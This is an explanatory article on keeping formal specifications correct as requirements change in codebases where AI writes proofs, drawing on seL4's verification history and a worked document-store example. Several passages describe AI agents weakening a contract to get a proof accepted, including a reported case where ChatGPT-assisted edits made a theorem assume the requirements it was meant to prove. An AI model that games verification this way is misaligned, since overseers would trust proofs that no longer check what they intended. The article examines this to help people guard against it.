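# Maintaining specifications as requirements change in AI-verified codebases

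## Specifications, proofs and assumptions in a verified codebase

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a precise description requires. A verified codebase is software that its developers maintain together with such a description, called the formal specification, and a computer-checked proof that the software meets it. The proof covers every possible input, which testing almost never can. Klein, Andronick and colleagues give an example in *seL4* of a one-line program that divides x by y if x is less than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests (x = 4 with y = 2, and x = 8 with y = 16) exercise every line and branch, and both pass, yet the program divides by zero when x is 0 and y is −1.

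Developers have verified an operating-system kernel and a C compiler in this way, but for decades only specialists used the method because the proofs took so much skilled labour. AI systems now do a growing share of that work. But software has to change, and a proof holds only for the exact code, specification and assumptions that went into it.

### Code, contract and proof

The code is the part that runs. The specification is a formal statement, in logic, of what the code must do or must never do. For a small routine it can be a contract of a few lines. Here is one for the absolute value of a number, in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler builds a program only after proving that the code meets its contracts:

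```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures 0 <= y
  ensures y == x || y == -x
```

Each `ensures` line is a postcondition, a statement that must be true whenever the routine returns. Together, these lines require the result to be non-negative and equal to either x or -x. Without the last line, the contract still looks reasonable, but the verifier would correctly accept a routine that returns 0 for every input, since zero is not negative.

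A contract can also include a precondition, which the specification assumes to be true before the code runs. Dafny's integers can be arbitrarily large, so this routine needs none. In C, where an ordinary integer usually occupies 32 bits, the most negative number has no positive counterpart that fits. The C version therefore needs a precondition that excludes that input, and anyone who calls the routine has to prove that they never pass it. The verifier uses only the contract when it checks callers, so a programmer can rewrite the body freely as long as it still satisfies the contract, but changing the contract may break any caller's proof.

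Larger programs also need invariants, which are properties of the system's state that every operation must preserve. An operating-system kernel may keep its waiting threads (the separate strands of running programs) in a linked list, with the invariant that each backward link points to the right neighbour. Even operations that have nothing to do with the list must preserve this invariant, because a stray write to memory in any of them could break it. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reports that around 80% of the properties proved about the seL4 kernel concern preserving invariants. These properties rarely matter to the kernel's users, but they explain why the code works, and most of the work of proof goes into them.

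The proof is a long script that leads from the code to the specification. A proof checker, which is a small program, accepts it only if every step follows by the rules of logic. The seL4 team used Isabelle/HOL, a large program for building proofs, but its checking component is small and separable. Klein and colleagues estimate that a programmer could write an independent checker in a few hundred lines. Not every verifier has such a small core. Dafny hands its proof obligations to Z3, an automatic solver, and users normally trust the solver's verdict without checking it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents building verified checkers for solver verdicts, so that users of Verus, a verifier for Rust, no longer had to trust Z3 for the packages tested.

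The rest is environment assumptions, which are what the proof takes for granted about the hardware, compiler, users or other software. The threat model is the part of these assumptions that states what an attacker can see and do. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the theorem to mean what people think it means. Newcomers tend to overlook that this includes the specification.

### From the specification to what people want

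Nobody wants a specification for its own sake. People want aircraft to stop and messages to stay private, and a program can affect such things only through the wires, screens and sensors that connect it to the world. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how the two relate in 1997, in an article called "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (requirements engineering is the study of what a system is for). Their framework has three kinds of statement:

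- The requirement, R, describes how people want the world to be once the system is running.
- The domain assumptions, D, describe how the world behaves whatever the program does.
- The specification, S, describes what the program does at its boundary with the world.

Two links then have to hold:

1. The code satisfies S.
2. D, S ⊢ R, which reads "from D and S together, R follows".

The letters vary between authors. Zave and Jackson wrote K for domain knowledge, and Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, wrote E for the environment. D comes from Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), whose lecture notes *A reference model for requirements engineering* also describe a real accident that Jackson used to teach the point. The requirement was that an aircraft could engage reverse thrust if and only if it was moving on the runway. Software cannot observe "moving on the runway" directly, so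 the specification allowed reverse thrust exactly when the wheel sensors sent pulses. This relied on two domain assumptions: the sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. One aircraft landed on a wet runway and aquaplaned, with its wheels not turning. The software blocked reverse thrust, as specified, and the aircraft overshot. A proof checker would have accepted the program, because the error was in the domain assumptions, D.

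The checker establishes only the first link. People are responsible for D, R and the step between them. Zave and Jackson's conditions for a finished job, which Jureta (2015) quotes in full in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, require both R and the domain knowledge to be "validated (checked informally)", R with the customer and the domain knowledge against the environment. They also require a proof of the second link, which the checker can verify if engineers have written D and R in logic, as they have for some properties. Somebody must still judge whether the formal R is what the customer wants and whether the formal D is true. Godfrey and colleagues distinguish proving things about a model, which is mathematics, from proving that the model is correct, which takes observation. But D and R more often exist only in prose or in someone's head, and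 the second link is then an argument that one engineer makes to another.

If that argument fails, the three ways to repair it are to strengthen S, assume more in D, or weaken R. The same notes use a traffic light to show how D shapes S. The requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide, and the specification is that the lights never show green in both directions at once. That is enough if drivers obey the lights and the power stays on. Where power cuts are common, the designers have to drop the second assumption and add a clause to S requiring the lights to flash red in all directions on battery power, while R stays the same.

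### seL4

The best-documented verified system is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system kernel reduced to the minimum that must run with full control of the machine. A team at the Australian research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales completed its proof in 2009, the first such proof for a whole general-purpose kernel. The kernel then had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The team described it at three levels. The abstract specification states what each operation does but not how. The executable specification, which the team derived from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third level is the C code that runs. For scheduling, the abstract specification allows the kernel to pick any thread that is ready to run, or to idle, while the executable specification fixes a rule based on priorities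 and turn-taking. Refinement proofs show that the executable specification allows every behaviour of the C code, and that the abstract specification allows every behaviour of the executable specification. The C code therefore does only what the abstract specification allows, for every input. This property is called functional correctness, and it is the first of Zave and Jackson's links.

The 2009 theorem assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were all correct. The boot code is about 1,200 lines that bring the kernel into its starting state. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the compiler and linker no longer have to be assumed correct on some processor architectures, because an automatic tool now verifies the compiled binary. Assembly, hardware and boot code are still assumed correct. The current list also includes the assumption that devices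 that write to memory directly, without going through the processor, are absent or well behaved. The project advises anyone who doubts the proof to worry about its assumptions.

For a kernel, as Jackson noted, the environment is the rest of the same computer and the programs running on it, so R has to include requirements on those programs. The seL4 team later formalized two such requirements, that no program can change data (integrity) or read it (confidentiality) without permission, and proved that the abstract specification implies both. The proof checker therefore checks part of the second link. The confidentiality proof covers only the channels in the formal model, which leaves out timing, so the theorem doesn't rule out a program inferring a secret from how long an operation takes. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, the seL4 developers' plain-language account, warns that formal proofs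 "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

Specification revision, a deliberate change to what is to be proved, began before the team had a finished theorem. The first refinement proof alone led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of them related to bugs in algorithms or design, such as missing checks on user input, and the team made the rest to ease the proof.

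### AI-verified codebases

The first verification of seL4 took about 20 person-years of proof work, including 9 on tools and libraries. Writing the abstract specification, the Haskell prototype and the C code took about 2.5 person-years, including design and testing. Martin Kleppmann (2025) calculates in *Prediction* that each line of C required 23 lines of proof and half a working day of proof work. Hardly anyone outside research could justify that much work, and those who could had a strong reason to avoid changing the code afterwards.

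In an AI-verified codebase, AI writes most of the proofs and often the code, while people are responsible for the specification. This became practical because by 2025 language models could write usable proof scripts, and their errors did little harm, since the checker rejects a wrong proof and the model tries again. In 2026, agents built large collections of verified security software, including the programs in Ada/SPARK (a language and toolset for high-assurance code) described in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026).

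A person can answer for a specification without writing it. Agents can already draft specifications from documentation, existing code and bug reports, and *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), which grew out of a roundtable discussion, expects that developers will still have to judge whether the drafts capture what users want. A codebase fits the definition if an AI drafted its specification and a person then read and accepted it. If nobody has read the specification, the proof still shows that the code matches it, but no one can vouch that the specification is right.

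Early results suggest that the risk has moved to the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* identifies a specification that departs from its published standard as the largest remaining danger, and its own project encountered one in the encoder for the encryption scheme FrodoKEM. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* calls the integrity of specifications "the weaker link". Specifications need protection because an agent told to get a proof through could weaken the contract if it is free to edit it. In the absolute-value example, it would only have to delete the contract's last line. Kleppmann also expects the difficulty to move to the specification, but he considers this progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing the proof by hand.

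These arguments mostly concern writing a specification for the first time, but verified systems can stay in use for many years afterwards. A request for a new feature changes R, and a new processor or kind of attack can make part of D false. S can stay the same when a programmer speeds up a routine or the proof tool is updated. In seL4, the proof work after a change has ranged from under a person-week to two person-years. Some of that work is proof repair, which means making a broken proof pass again after code, definitions or tools have changed. An AI can use a proof checker to confirm that a repair has succeeded, but there is no such check for whether a specification has been revised correctly. A stale specification, which the code still satisfies but which no longer matches what people need, is the hardest case to notice because the proof still passes, as it would have for the aircraft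 on the wet runway. If AI takes over the proofs, what must people still do after each change?

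## How a changed requirement reaches the specification

The work people still have to do after a change depends on whether the change alters any of the proof checker's input. A small invented example shows how.

A company keeps its staff's documents in a verified document store. The store records the account number of each document's owner and keeps a set, `accounts`, of all current account numbers. When somebody leaves, an administrator runs `delete_user`, which removes that person's number from `accounts`. The documents stay in the store because the company has to retain them for some years.

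The requirement, R, is that people can read their own documents and nobody else's. The specification, S, turns this into a rule about the program:

```
read(u, d) succeeds  ⇔  u = owner(d)
```

Here u is an account number, d is a document, and the double arrow means "exactly when". The code satisfies the rule and the checker accepts the proof. Deriving R from S also requires some domain assumptions, D: the log-in service matches each request to the right account, and an account number belongs permanently to one person. Nobody wrote down the second assumption, because it had always been true.

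### Owners want to share documents

The staff ask for a way to share documents with colleagues. R has now changed, but the checker still accepts the store, since the code and S are the same as before. Nothing fails until a person edits S. The store gains a list of account numbers, `shared(d)`, for each document, and S becomes:

```
read(u, d) succeeds  ⇔  u = owner(d)  or  u ∈ shared(d)
invariant: for every document d, shared(d) ⊆ accounts
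```

The invariant means every number on a sharing list belongs to a live account. Whoever writes the new S also has to decide points the request left open, such as whether a colleague who receives a document may share it with others.

Two proofs now fail. The proof of `read` fails because the old code turns away colleagues the new rule lets in. This failure depends on the words "exactly when". If the rule had been that a read succeeds *only* when u is the owner or on the list, the old code would have satisfied it, because it never lets in anyone the new rule excludes. The checker would then have accepted a store in which sharing doesn't work.

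The failure of `delete_user` is more surprising, since nobody edited it. But every operation has to preserve every invariant, and there is a new one. The proof now has to establish that if `shared(d) ⊆ accounts` holds before the deletion of u, then `shared(d) ⊆ accounts \ {u}` holds after it. That is false whenever u is on a sharing list. If Ana shares a report with Ben, and an administrator then deletes Ben's account, his number is still on the report's list but no longer in `accounts`. No amount of proof repair can help, because the statement to be proved is untrue. Something else has to give:

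- `delete_user` could also take the number off every sharing list. The invariant stays, but deletion becomes slower, and Ben's access does not return if the company restores his account.
- `delete_user` could refuse to delete anyone with whom a document is shared. The proof would pass, and administrators would be unable to remove most of the staff who leave.
- The team could drop the invariant and leave dead numbers on the lists. The old proof of `delete_user` would pass again with no change to the code. This is harmless as long as nobody else ever receives Ben's number.

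An AI could carry out any of these and get the proof accepted. Which one is right depends on what the company wants, and nobody had thought to ask before the proof failed. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), a report on finishing the proofs of a garbage collector (the component that reclaims unused memory), similarly counts a failed invariant as a result, because the failure changed the task from repairing a proof script to choosing a better invariant. It also warns against strengthening preconditions just to make a proof easier.

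Suppose the team takes the first option, so that `delete_user` clears the sharing lists.

### Account numbers come back into use

The store gets its account numbers from a separate account service, which nobody has verified. A year later, the people who run that service start reissuing the numbers of deleted accounts. David had number 1041 before he left, and Carla receives it when she joins. David's old payslips are still in the store with 1041 as their owner, so `read` succeeds when Carla opens one.

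Every proof still passes, correctly, because Carla's number equals the owner's number and the rule allows such a read. D has changed, although the code and S have not. A number no longer identifies one person, so the argument from S to R no longer holds. Carla does not get access to the documents that colleagues had shared with David, but only because `delete_user` cleared the lists. If the team had dropped the invariant instead, she would have access to those too.

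The documentation for Cedar, a language for writing access rules, warns of the same problem. Cedar's developers modelled the language in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved properties of the model. One property they advertise is that Cedar refuses any request unless a rule explicitly permits it. Suppose a rule lets the user "alice" view some files, Alice leaves, and a new employee takes the username "alice". The new employee gets the old Alice's access, and the advertised property still holds because a rule permits "alice". The guide to writing rules says that Cedar "can't distinguish between the new user and the old". The documentation and the guide both tell developers to refer to people by identifiers that nobody will ever reuse. AWS's *Use user IDs in IAM policies for access control and automation* gives the same advice for Amazon's cloud accounts, where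 reusing the username j.doe would give John Doe's permissions to Jane Doe.

This advice repairs D and leaves S unchanged. The document store's owners could do the same by getting the account service to stop. If they can't, they have to strengthen S. For example, they could add an invariant that every owner is a live account, and have `delete_user` hand a leaver's documents to an archive account. Once somebody writes that invariant down, the proof of `delete_user` fails again, and a programmer or an AI can work on the problem.

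They could also move the assumption into S by adding a precondition to the routine that creates accounts, requiring that the number has never been used before. The checker can then detect a later breach only if the account service is also verified, because its programmers would be unable to prove that they meet the precondition. If the service isn't verified, the store has to keep a list of every number it has ever received and reject repeats as it runs.

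### An attacker times the replies

The designers made sure from the start that if u may not read d, the reply is the same whether or not d exists, so that it doesn't reveal which documents exist. But the code replies at once if d doesn't exist, and otherwise checks the owner and searches the sharing list first. An attacker who sends the same request thousands of times and averages the delays can therefore find out whether the store holds a document called "redundancies".

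Again every proof passes, because S covers whether a read succeeds but not how long it takes. R may not have changed either, if the company always meant that outsiders should learn nothing. The threat model, which is part of D, has changed. It had assumed that attackers see replies but do not time them. seL4's confidentiality proof has a similar limit, which seL4's developers call standard for proofs about information flow. They say such proofs "can never be absolute".

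Revising S is harder here than adding a clause to the sharing rule. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) gives an example of a specification that does cover timing, for a library that encrypts internet traffic. It requires that no branch in the code depend on the secret key and that the pattern of memory accesses reveal nothing about the key. This restricts what the running time can depend on, without measuring the time itself. A version for the document store would require that, for any two stores that differ only in documents closed to u, the code take the same branches and touch the same memory addresses when u sends both the same request.

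The new requirement compares two runs, while the original rule concerns one run at a time. *L4.verified 3 years later* (Klein, 2012) gives this as a reason why confidentiality was harder to prove for seL4 than integrity. Reading does not change the system's state, so a confidentiality proof has to compare two runs. Refinement does not always preserve such properties, so a proof about the abstract specification may not apply to the code. After such a change, the old proof may be of little use.

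### Which changes break a proof

The checker's input is the code, S, and whatever part of D engineers have written in logic. An edit to any of these can break a proof. The input excludes R and the rest of D by design, because a specification, as Jackson defines it, gives the implementer enough information to build the machine without further knowledge of the environment. New information about the environment therefore affects the proof only when a person adds it to S or to the formal assumptions. The table applies this to the document store and adds three changes that the example has not covered.

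| Change | What changes first | What the checker reports | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer speeds up `read` | Code | Rejects the code if the old proof no longer fits | A programmer or an AI repairs the proof |
| Staff want to share documents | R | Accepts everything until someone edits S, then rejects `read` and `delete_user` | People choose the new rule and what deletion should do; an AI can do the rest |
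| The account service reuses numbers | D | Accepts everything | Someone who knows both systems has to spot it; the team then restores D or strengthens S |
| An attacker times replies | D (the threat model) | Accepts everything | Security staff have to spot it; people decide how much S should cover |
| A new law gives auditors access to all documents | R | Accepts everything | Someone who follows the law has to bring it to the team, which revises S |
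| Someone weakens S to get a proof through | S | Accepts everything | A reviewer has to compare the old S with the new |

A verifier cannot distinguish a changed requirement from a weakened contract, because the code can pass in both cases. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker et al., 2026) tested both with a benchmark of 62 short textbook programs in Dafny, each with an English description and a formal contract, and incorrect variants of them. In 62 of the variants, the English had changed but the contract had not, as happens when a specification goes stale. In another 120, the contract had changed, sometimes together with the code. Dafny accepted all 182. Only variants that verified were included in the benchmark, so the result shows what a verifier cannot detect, not how often such mismatches arise in practice.

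Language models can do some of the comparison. When Amster and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the English and the contract together, it missed a quarter of the cases in which the English had changed. In their tool, one model translates the contract into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the two English texts. The tool caught 94.5% of all the Dafny mismatches and wrongly flagged about 8% of the correct contracts. This could help with a new law or feature if somebody has written down the new requirement. It would not help with the account numbers, because the requirement and the contract still agree there, and the problem is an assumption that appears in neither.

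Teams that write specifications in ordinary prose and have AI agents generate the code face a similar gap. According to *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), the tools for this approach deal with code that departs from its specification. Developers who wanted to detect outdated specifications had to build their own checks, which were costly, and unreliable when agents ran them. One developer's command worked about half the time.

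*Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) documents a real example of the last row of the table. With suggestions from ChatGPT, the team tried to prove that a controller for two connected water tanks met four requirements, among them that neither tank overflows. After 59 substantive versions, 36 of which did not build, they had one that Isabelle accepted with no gaps. When they compared it with their first outline, they found that 16 of the 100 original statements and definitions had materially changed. The final theorem assumed three of the four requirements it was supposed to prove. The safety limit had changed from "below capacity" to "at or below capacity", so a completely full tank counted as safe.

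Several of the 16 changes were improvements, such as filling in a definition that the outline had left blank, though the researchers classified the changes by their own judgement. They do not object to a specification changing, and use "drift" to mean a series of accepted edits that alters the question without an explicit decision to do so. A broken proof is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. When `delete_user` failed, the quickest way to make it pass was to delete the invariant, and someone who saw only the final result could not tell there had been a choice.

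### Why requirements keep changing

It is tempting to think that a more careful team would have got S right the first time. The software researcher Meir Lehman gave a reason to doubt this in 1980, in a paper that *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020) summarizes and quotes at length. He sorted programs into three types:

- S-type programs, where the S is for specification, are completely defined by a formal statement of the problem. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classification* (2017) lists examples such as finding the lowest common multiple of two integers. Such a program is "conceptually static". Programmers may make it faster or clearer, but the right output for each input never changes.
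- P-type programs solve a problem that people can state exactly but can only solve approximately, such as choosing a good move in chess. People judge them by how well the answers work.
- E-type programs carry out some human activity and become embedded in the world. Operating systems, stock trading and inventory management are examples.

E-type programs change the most. People cannot state the problem fully in advance, and they discover what they left out by using the program. The world also changes independently, as when the account service began to reuse numbers. Using the program changes what people do. Once staff can share documents, they will keep their teams' files in the store and soon want to share with whole departments, and the store will hold more that is worth attacking. Under Lehman's law of continuing change, a program of this type has to keep adapting or become steadily less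 useful. He wrote that an E-type program might be "formally correct but useless". His statistical laws rested on data from few systems, but the law of continuing change needs little data because it follows from what such programs are for.

A verified codebase is E-type as a whole, but its modules are S-type. Lehman held that developers can always keep dividing a large program until every module is S-type, and that they may treat each such module as complete and correct for the moment. In the document store, contracts make the modules S-type. For example, `read` is S-type relative to its contract, and a checker can settle whether it is correct. Changes to the store as a whole reach the modules as new contracts.

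The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that keeping these matters apart was the whole purpose of a specification. In *In reply to comments*, he called the specification a "logical firewall" between two problems. The correctness problem is how to build something that meets the specification, and the pleasantness problem is whether something that meets it is what we would like to have. He wanted to separate them because people solve the first by symbol manipulation and the second by psychology and experiment. AI systems and proof checkers have made great progress on the symbol manipulation. Dijkstra's separation lets them repair the proof of `delete_user` without any information about the company, and it is also why the reused numbers had no effect on the proof.

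Dijkstra admitted that the software industry rarely keeps the two problems apart. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, in Communications of the ACM, calls specification the Achilles' heel of formal verification, partly because specifications are "constantly changing". Work on the correctness problem also helps people find out what they want, though only about matters that S already covers. The failed proof of `delete_user`, for example, raised a question about what the company wanted. Something similar happened on a larger scale in seL4's first refinement proof.

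seL4 is a kernel, which makes it E-type in Lehman's terms, and its history fits the pattern of E-type programs. Klein charted the size of its abstract specification over several years and found that developers added new features at every stage, and that these caused the main large changes. The fastpath, a faster route through the kernel, mostly changed the C code and hardly affected the specification.

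## What new features have cost in seL4

Verifying seL4's fastpath took one experienced engineer seven months of part-time work, about five person-months in all. Changing how programs reply to each other's messages took about a person-year, though it affected less than 5% of the kernel's code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report both figures in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, which describes how they built seL4 and kept its proofs up to date as the kernel changed. They tallied every contributor's effort on the fastpath week by week, but their other figures for the effort of making changes are rougher. They write that they cannot quantify this effort in general and can only describe the cases they have met.

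| Change | Share of the code | Time to build | Time to re-verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | Small | About a day | 2–3 days |
| System call that batches existing ones | Not given | A day | Under a person-week |
| Fastpath | Not given | Not given | 5 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code changed, 37% added | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
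| Reply capabilities | Under 5% | Not given | About 1 person-year |

### Optimisations and a batching call

Optimisations take little re-verification effort because of how the team layered the proof. A faster version of a routine changes the C code, and sometimes the executable specification, but not the abstract specification or the theorems about it. Klein and Kolanski (2021), in the slides *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification*, credit this layering with protecting the proofs against many optimisations. For local changes that users cannot observe, the effort of re-verification was always low and roughly proportional to the size of the change. In one case, engineers cut a patch of about 20 lines to a single line because they already knew from the proof that certain invariants held.

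The fastpath was the exception and took more work, partly because the team had to extend its verification framework to handle it. The team also found a few defects in rare cases during verification. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles before verification and 259 after the team added checks to fix the defects. Later optimisation reduced the verified version to 227 cycles, while the best unverified version takes 188. Klein and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to verifying that version too. But its speed comes from many small tricks, some specific to one generation of processor, and each round of re-verification yields a smaller speedup, so the verified fastpath remains slower.

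The batching call is a real new feature, since programs can ask for something they could not ask for before, and the abstract specification has to describe it. It runs a specific short sequence of existing system calls (requests that a program makes to the kernel) as one indivisible step. Proving that it preserves the invariants is easy for a reason that applies to any sequence. If operation a preserves an invariant I, and so does operation b, then a followed by b preserves it too:

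```
{I} a {I}   and   {I} b {I}   give   {I} a; b {I}
```

Here `{I} a {I}` means that if `I` holds before `a` runs, it holds afterwards. The team had already proved the statements on the left. The remaining work was mostly specifying the new call and showing that the code matched the specification.

### Interrupts, page tables and address spaces

The team built seL4 in stages. The first version did not handle interrupts (signals devices use to get the processor's attention), and all programs shared one address space, or view of memory. The final version added interrupts, separate address spaces, and the page tables that the ARM processor uses to translate each program's addresses into physical ones.

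This was the largest of the changes by volume, and re-verifying the kernel took about 32% of the time the team had spent on verification until then. The effort came from many new invariants about the new data structures, which the old operations also had to preserve, even though most of those operations had not been edited. The existing invariants needed only minor adjustments.

### Reply capabilities

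In seL4, a program can act on an object only if it holds a capability for it, an unforgeable token that identifies the object and carries rights over it. When program A sends program B a request and waits for the answer, B needs the right to reply to A. After finishing the first refinement proof, the team decided to have the kernel give B this right as a reply capability, created when the message arrives. The reply capability works once, and the kernel deletes it as soon as B has used it. This change made such exchanges more efficient. The kernel treats reply capabilities like any others in most respects.

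Until then the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under tight constraints, because both operations are safe only if many facts hold beforehand. For example, the kernel must not reuse a block of memory while anything still refers to the object in it. Searching the whole system for references would be slow, so seL4 maintains a tree that records which capability came from which. A family of invariants guarantees that this record is complete and correctly ordered, so the kernel can quickly compare neighbouring pointers instead of searching. A capability that appeared in the wrong place, or vanished at the wrong moment, could make the comparison give the wrong answer.

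After the change, creation and deletion happened during message passing, on many code paths where they had never happened before. The engineers had to prove the preconditions for each path, and some turned out to be false. In those cases they either wrote a special proof for the exception or changed an existing invariant, which they then had to prove again for the entire kernel.

Klein and colleagues estimate that the change took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. That percentage, like the 32% for interrupts and page tables, implies an original effort of roughly five or six person-years. The finished proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, so both percentages seem to compare a change with the work done up to that time. They would be smaller as shares of the completed proof.

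### Why cost follows the invariants

Per line of code touched, reply capabilities cost something like five times as much as interrupts and page tables, or more. Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, offers an informal explanation of how the work grows: to verify n properties over k lines of code, engineers have to write something like n × k lines of proof. The same arithmetic works with operations in place of lines. If a kernel has k operations and n invariants, each invariant must survive each operation, which makes n × k things to prove. A change then adds work as follows:

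- Rewriting one operation reopens at most n proofs.
- Adding Δk operations and Δn invariants creates nΔk + kΔn + ΔnΔk new ones. The middle term, kΔn, is the work of checking old code against new invariants.
- Altering m invariants reopens m × k proofs, even if hardly any code has changed.

The team proved about 80 invariants of the executable specification. With a hypothetical 200 operations, that makes 16,000 proofs, one for each pair of operation and invariant. Rewriting one operation means revisiting at most 80 of them, while changing ten invariants means revisiting 2,000. Most of the 2,000 will be trivial, because an operation preserves any invariant about data it never touches, and tools can handle many of these cases. The 2,000 is therefore an upper bound, and the actual work depends on how many operations touch the same data. In a microkernel, many do. For the first refinement proof,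 the team found that 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants and only 20% into showing that the two descriptions of the kernel correspond.

This also explains why the same feature can take little work to add to one system and a lot in another. A designer sees how a new feature affects users, but its effect on the invariants depends on choices that earlier engineers made for speed or convenience, which an outsider can't easily see.

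### Specification edits and proof repair

Klein and colleagues do not report how much of the person-year for reply capabilities went into deciding and writing down new intended behaviour, and how much into getting proofs to pass again. That split would help show what people must still do after each change. Their figure for re-verification combines edits to the abstract specification, new or altered invariants, and repaired proofs. They separate only the design and implementation of a feature from the later re-verification of the kernel. Specification work falls on both sides of that division. The team translated its Haskell prototype automatically into the executable specification, so a designer who wrote a feature in Haskell was already writing a specification.

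We can still put a rough upper limit on the time spent specifying the new features. The whole abstract specification, which includes interrupts and address spaces, took about four person-months to write. Even if the text for those features had taken all four months, that would be less than a quarter of the time the team spent re-verifying the kernel after adding them. The limit is loose, since it is unclear whether the four months include later corrections, but it suggests that proof work took most of the time. Only one revision of the abstract specification, which the team needed for the confidentiality proof, has its own entry in the accounts, and its 18.5 person-months combine the new specification and the updated proofs.

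The article gives more detail on the number of edits than on the work they took. About half of the roughly 500 specification changes during the first refinement proof responded to bugs. Some bugs were side effects that briefly broke a global invariant in the middle of an operation. Others were assumptions about the kernel's state that did not always hold. A surprising number were simple typos in the executable specification, even though the team had already tested it fairly well.

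Klein and colleagues do not say how many of the 300 changes to the abstract specification involved a decision about what the kernel should do. Adding a missing check on user input probably did, because the abstract specification describes error reporting precisely, and if the kernel has to reject some input, somebody has to choose what the caller is told. But an engineer could rearrange a definition to make a proof go through without asking anybody what users need.

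The second refinement proof, which connects the executable specification to the C code, led to 78 more changes to the two specifications. The team made 44 of them to ease the proof. In the other 34, the team added implementation limits that users needed to know about, such as the maximum size of address space identifiers, because the specification went beyond what the code could do. The same proof uncovered 144 bugs in the C code. Most were typing errors and misreadings, but some arose because a programmer had not updated every relevant part of the code after a change in the specification.

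Since then, the team has no longer needed to change the verified code to fix implementation bugs. Klein and Kolanski add that the specification may still need changing.

### The mixed-criticality configuration

None of the early changes was as large as support for mixed-criticality systems (MCS), which Proofcraft (2026) calls the largest new feature in seL4. Members of the verification team founded Proofcraft in 2021. A mixed-criticality system runs software whose failure would be dangerous on the same processor as software whose failure would only be annoying. For example, one computer in a car might control the brakes and play the music.

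The original kernel kept the two apart in memory but had no good way to stop one from using up the other's processor time. It scheduled threads by priority and gave threads of equal priority turns, so a high-priority program that never paused could keep all lower-priority programs from running. *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) calls this scheme, which seL4 had inherited from earlier kernels, "highly simplistic and somewhat unprincipled". Anna Lyons, Gernot Heiser and two colleagues published a replacement design in 2018, in which capabilities also authorise access to processor time (Trustworthy Systems, *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4*). A new kind of kernel object, the scheduling context, holds a budget of processor time. A supervisor can then give the music player a limited budget and rely on the kernel to enforce it.

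MCS changed the kernel's interface, data structures and invariants all at once. In the talk *seL4 verification*, Proofcraft engineer McInerney (2024) lists what made the verification difficult. The kernel's code grew by about 15%, with new system calls and two new kinds of object, and many existing functions became much longer. The team needed new invariants, and the change affected old ones. Earlier features, such as a faster way of finding the next thread to run, had fitted into the existing proofs, but McInerney describes MCS as a large and invasive change.

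One loop from the talk shows how a small piece of scheduling code can produce an obligation for the whole kernel. The kernel stores a budget as a list of refills, each of which is an amount of time that becomes available at a certain moment. Before a thread runs, the first refill must contain at least twice the kernel's worst-case execution time, the longest that any kernel operation can take. If it contains less, the kernel merges it with the next refill, and repeats this until there is enough:

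```
while first refill < 2 × WCET:
    merge the first refill with the next one
```

Suppose the worst-case execution time (WCET) is 10 microseconds and the refills are 5, 8 and 12. The first merge gives 13 and the second gives 25, so the loop stops because the total has reached 2 × WCET, or 20. If the only refills were 5 and 8, merging them would give 13 and the loop could never reach 20. To prove that the loop terminates, the engineers therefore need a new system-wide invariant that every scheduling context has a total budget of at least 2 × WCET, and every kernel operation has to preserve it. They also have to rule out overflow when the kernel adds up the refills, and show that the C code, which stores the refills in a circular buffer, matches a specification that treats them as a plain list.

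Because of the need for a proof, the kernel cannot accept a budget smaller than 2 × WCET (worst-case execution time), even though such a budget might seem reasonable to someone configuring a system.

The verification took far longer than planned. In April 2020, Heiser and colleagues wrote that they expected it to finish "in early 2020". Later, in a comment under his microkerneldude blog post *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), Heiser described the work as ongoing and "not fully funded yet". The seL4 Foundation announced in *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* that Proofcraft had set up the framework for the proof about the C code, with its theorems about some 500 functions. A member company's donation had paid for this work, and the foundation was seeking money for the rest. By late 2024 the team had finished the invariants of the abstract specification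 and was working on the refinement proofs. On 29 June 2026, Proofcraft announced that it had proved functional correctness for the MCS kernel on RISC-V, one of the processor architectures that seL4 supports. The company is now carrying the proof over to 64-bit Arm with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

Eight years passed between the published design and the proof, but gaps in funding mean that the work itself took less time, and nobody has published the number of person-years. Funding and difficulty contributed to the delay, and Proofcraft's *seL4 verification roadmap* points to another cause, the trouble of verifying several versions in parallel. The foundation planned to make MCS the default only after it was verified, so the team had to maintain proofs of the kernel without MCS while building proofs of the kernel with it. Any change to code that both versions share could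 break both sets of proofs.

The same month, Proofcraft finished a much smaller change to scheduling. seL4's proof of confidentiality had required developers to divide processor time among separate domains, which are groups of programs, according to a schedule fixed when they built the kernel. The proof was sound, but many developers found this requirement hard to work with, because a virtual machine needs long stretches of time while it boots, whereas a system in normal operation needs short ones to stay responsive. Proofcraft added and verified an interface through which a system can load a new schedule at run time. The company gives no figure for the effort.

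### Predicting the cost

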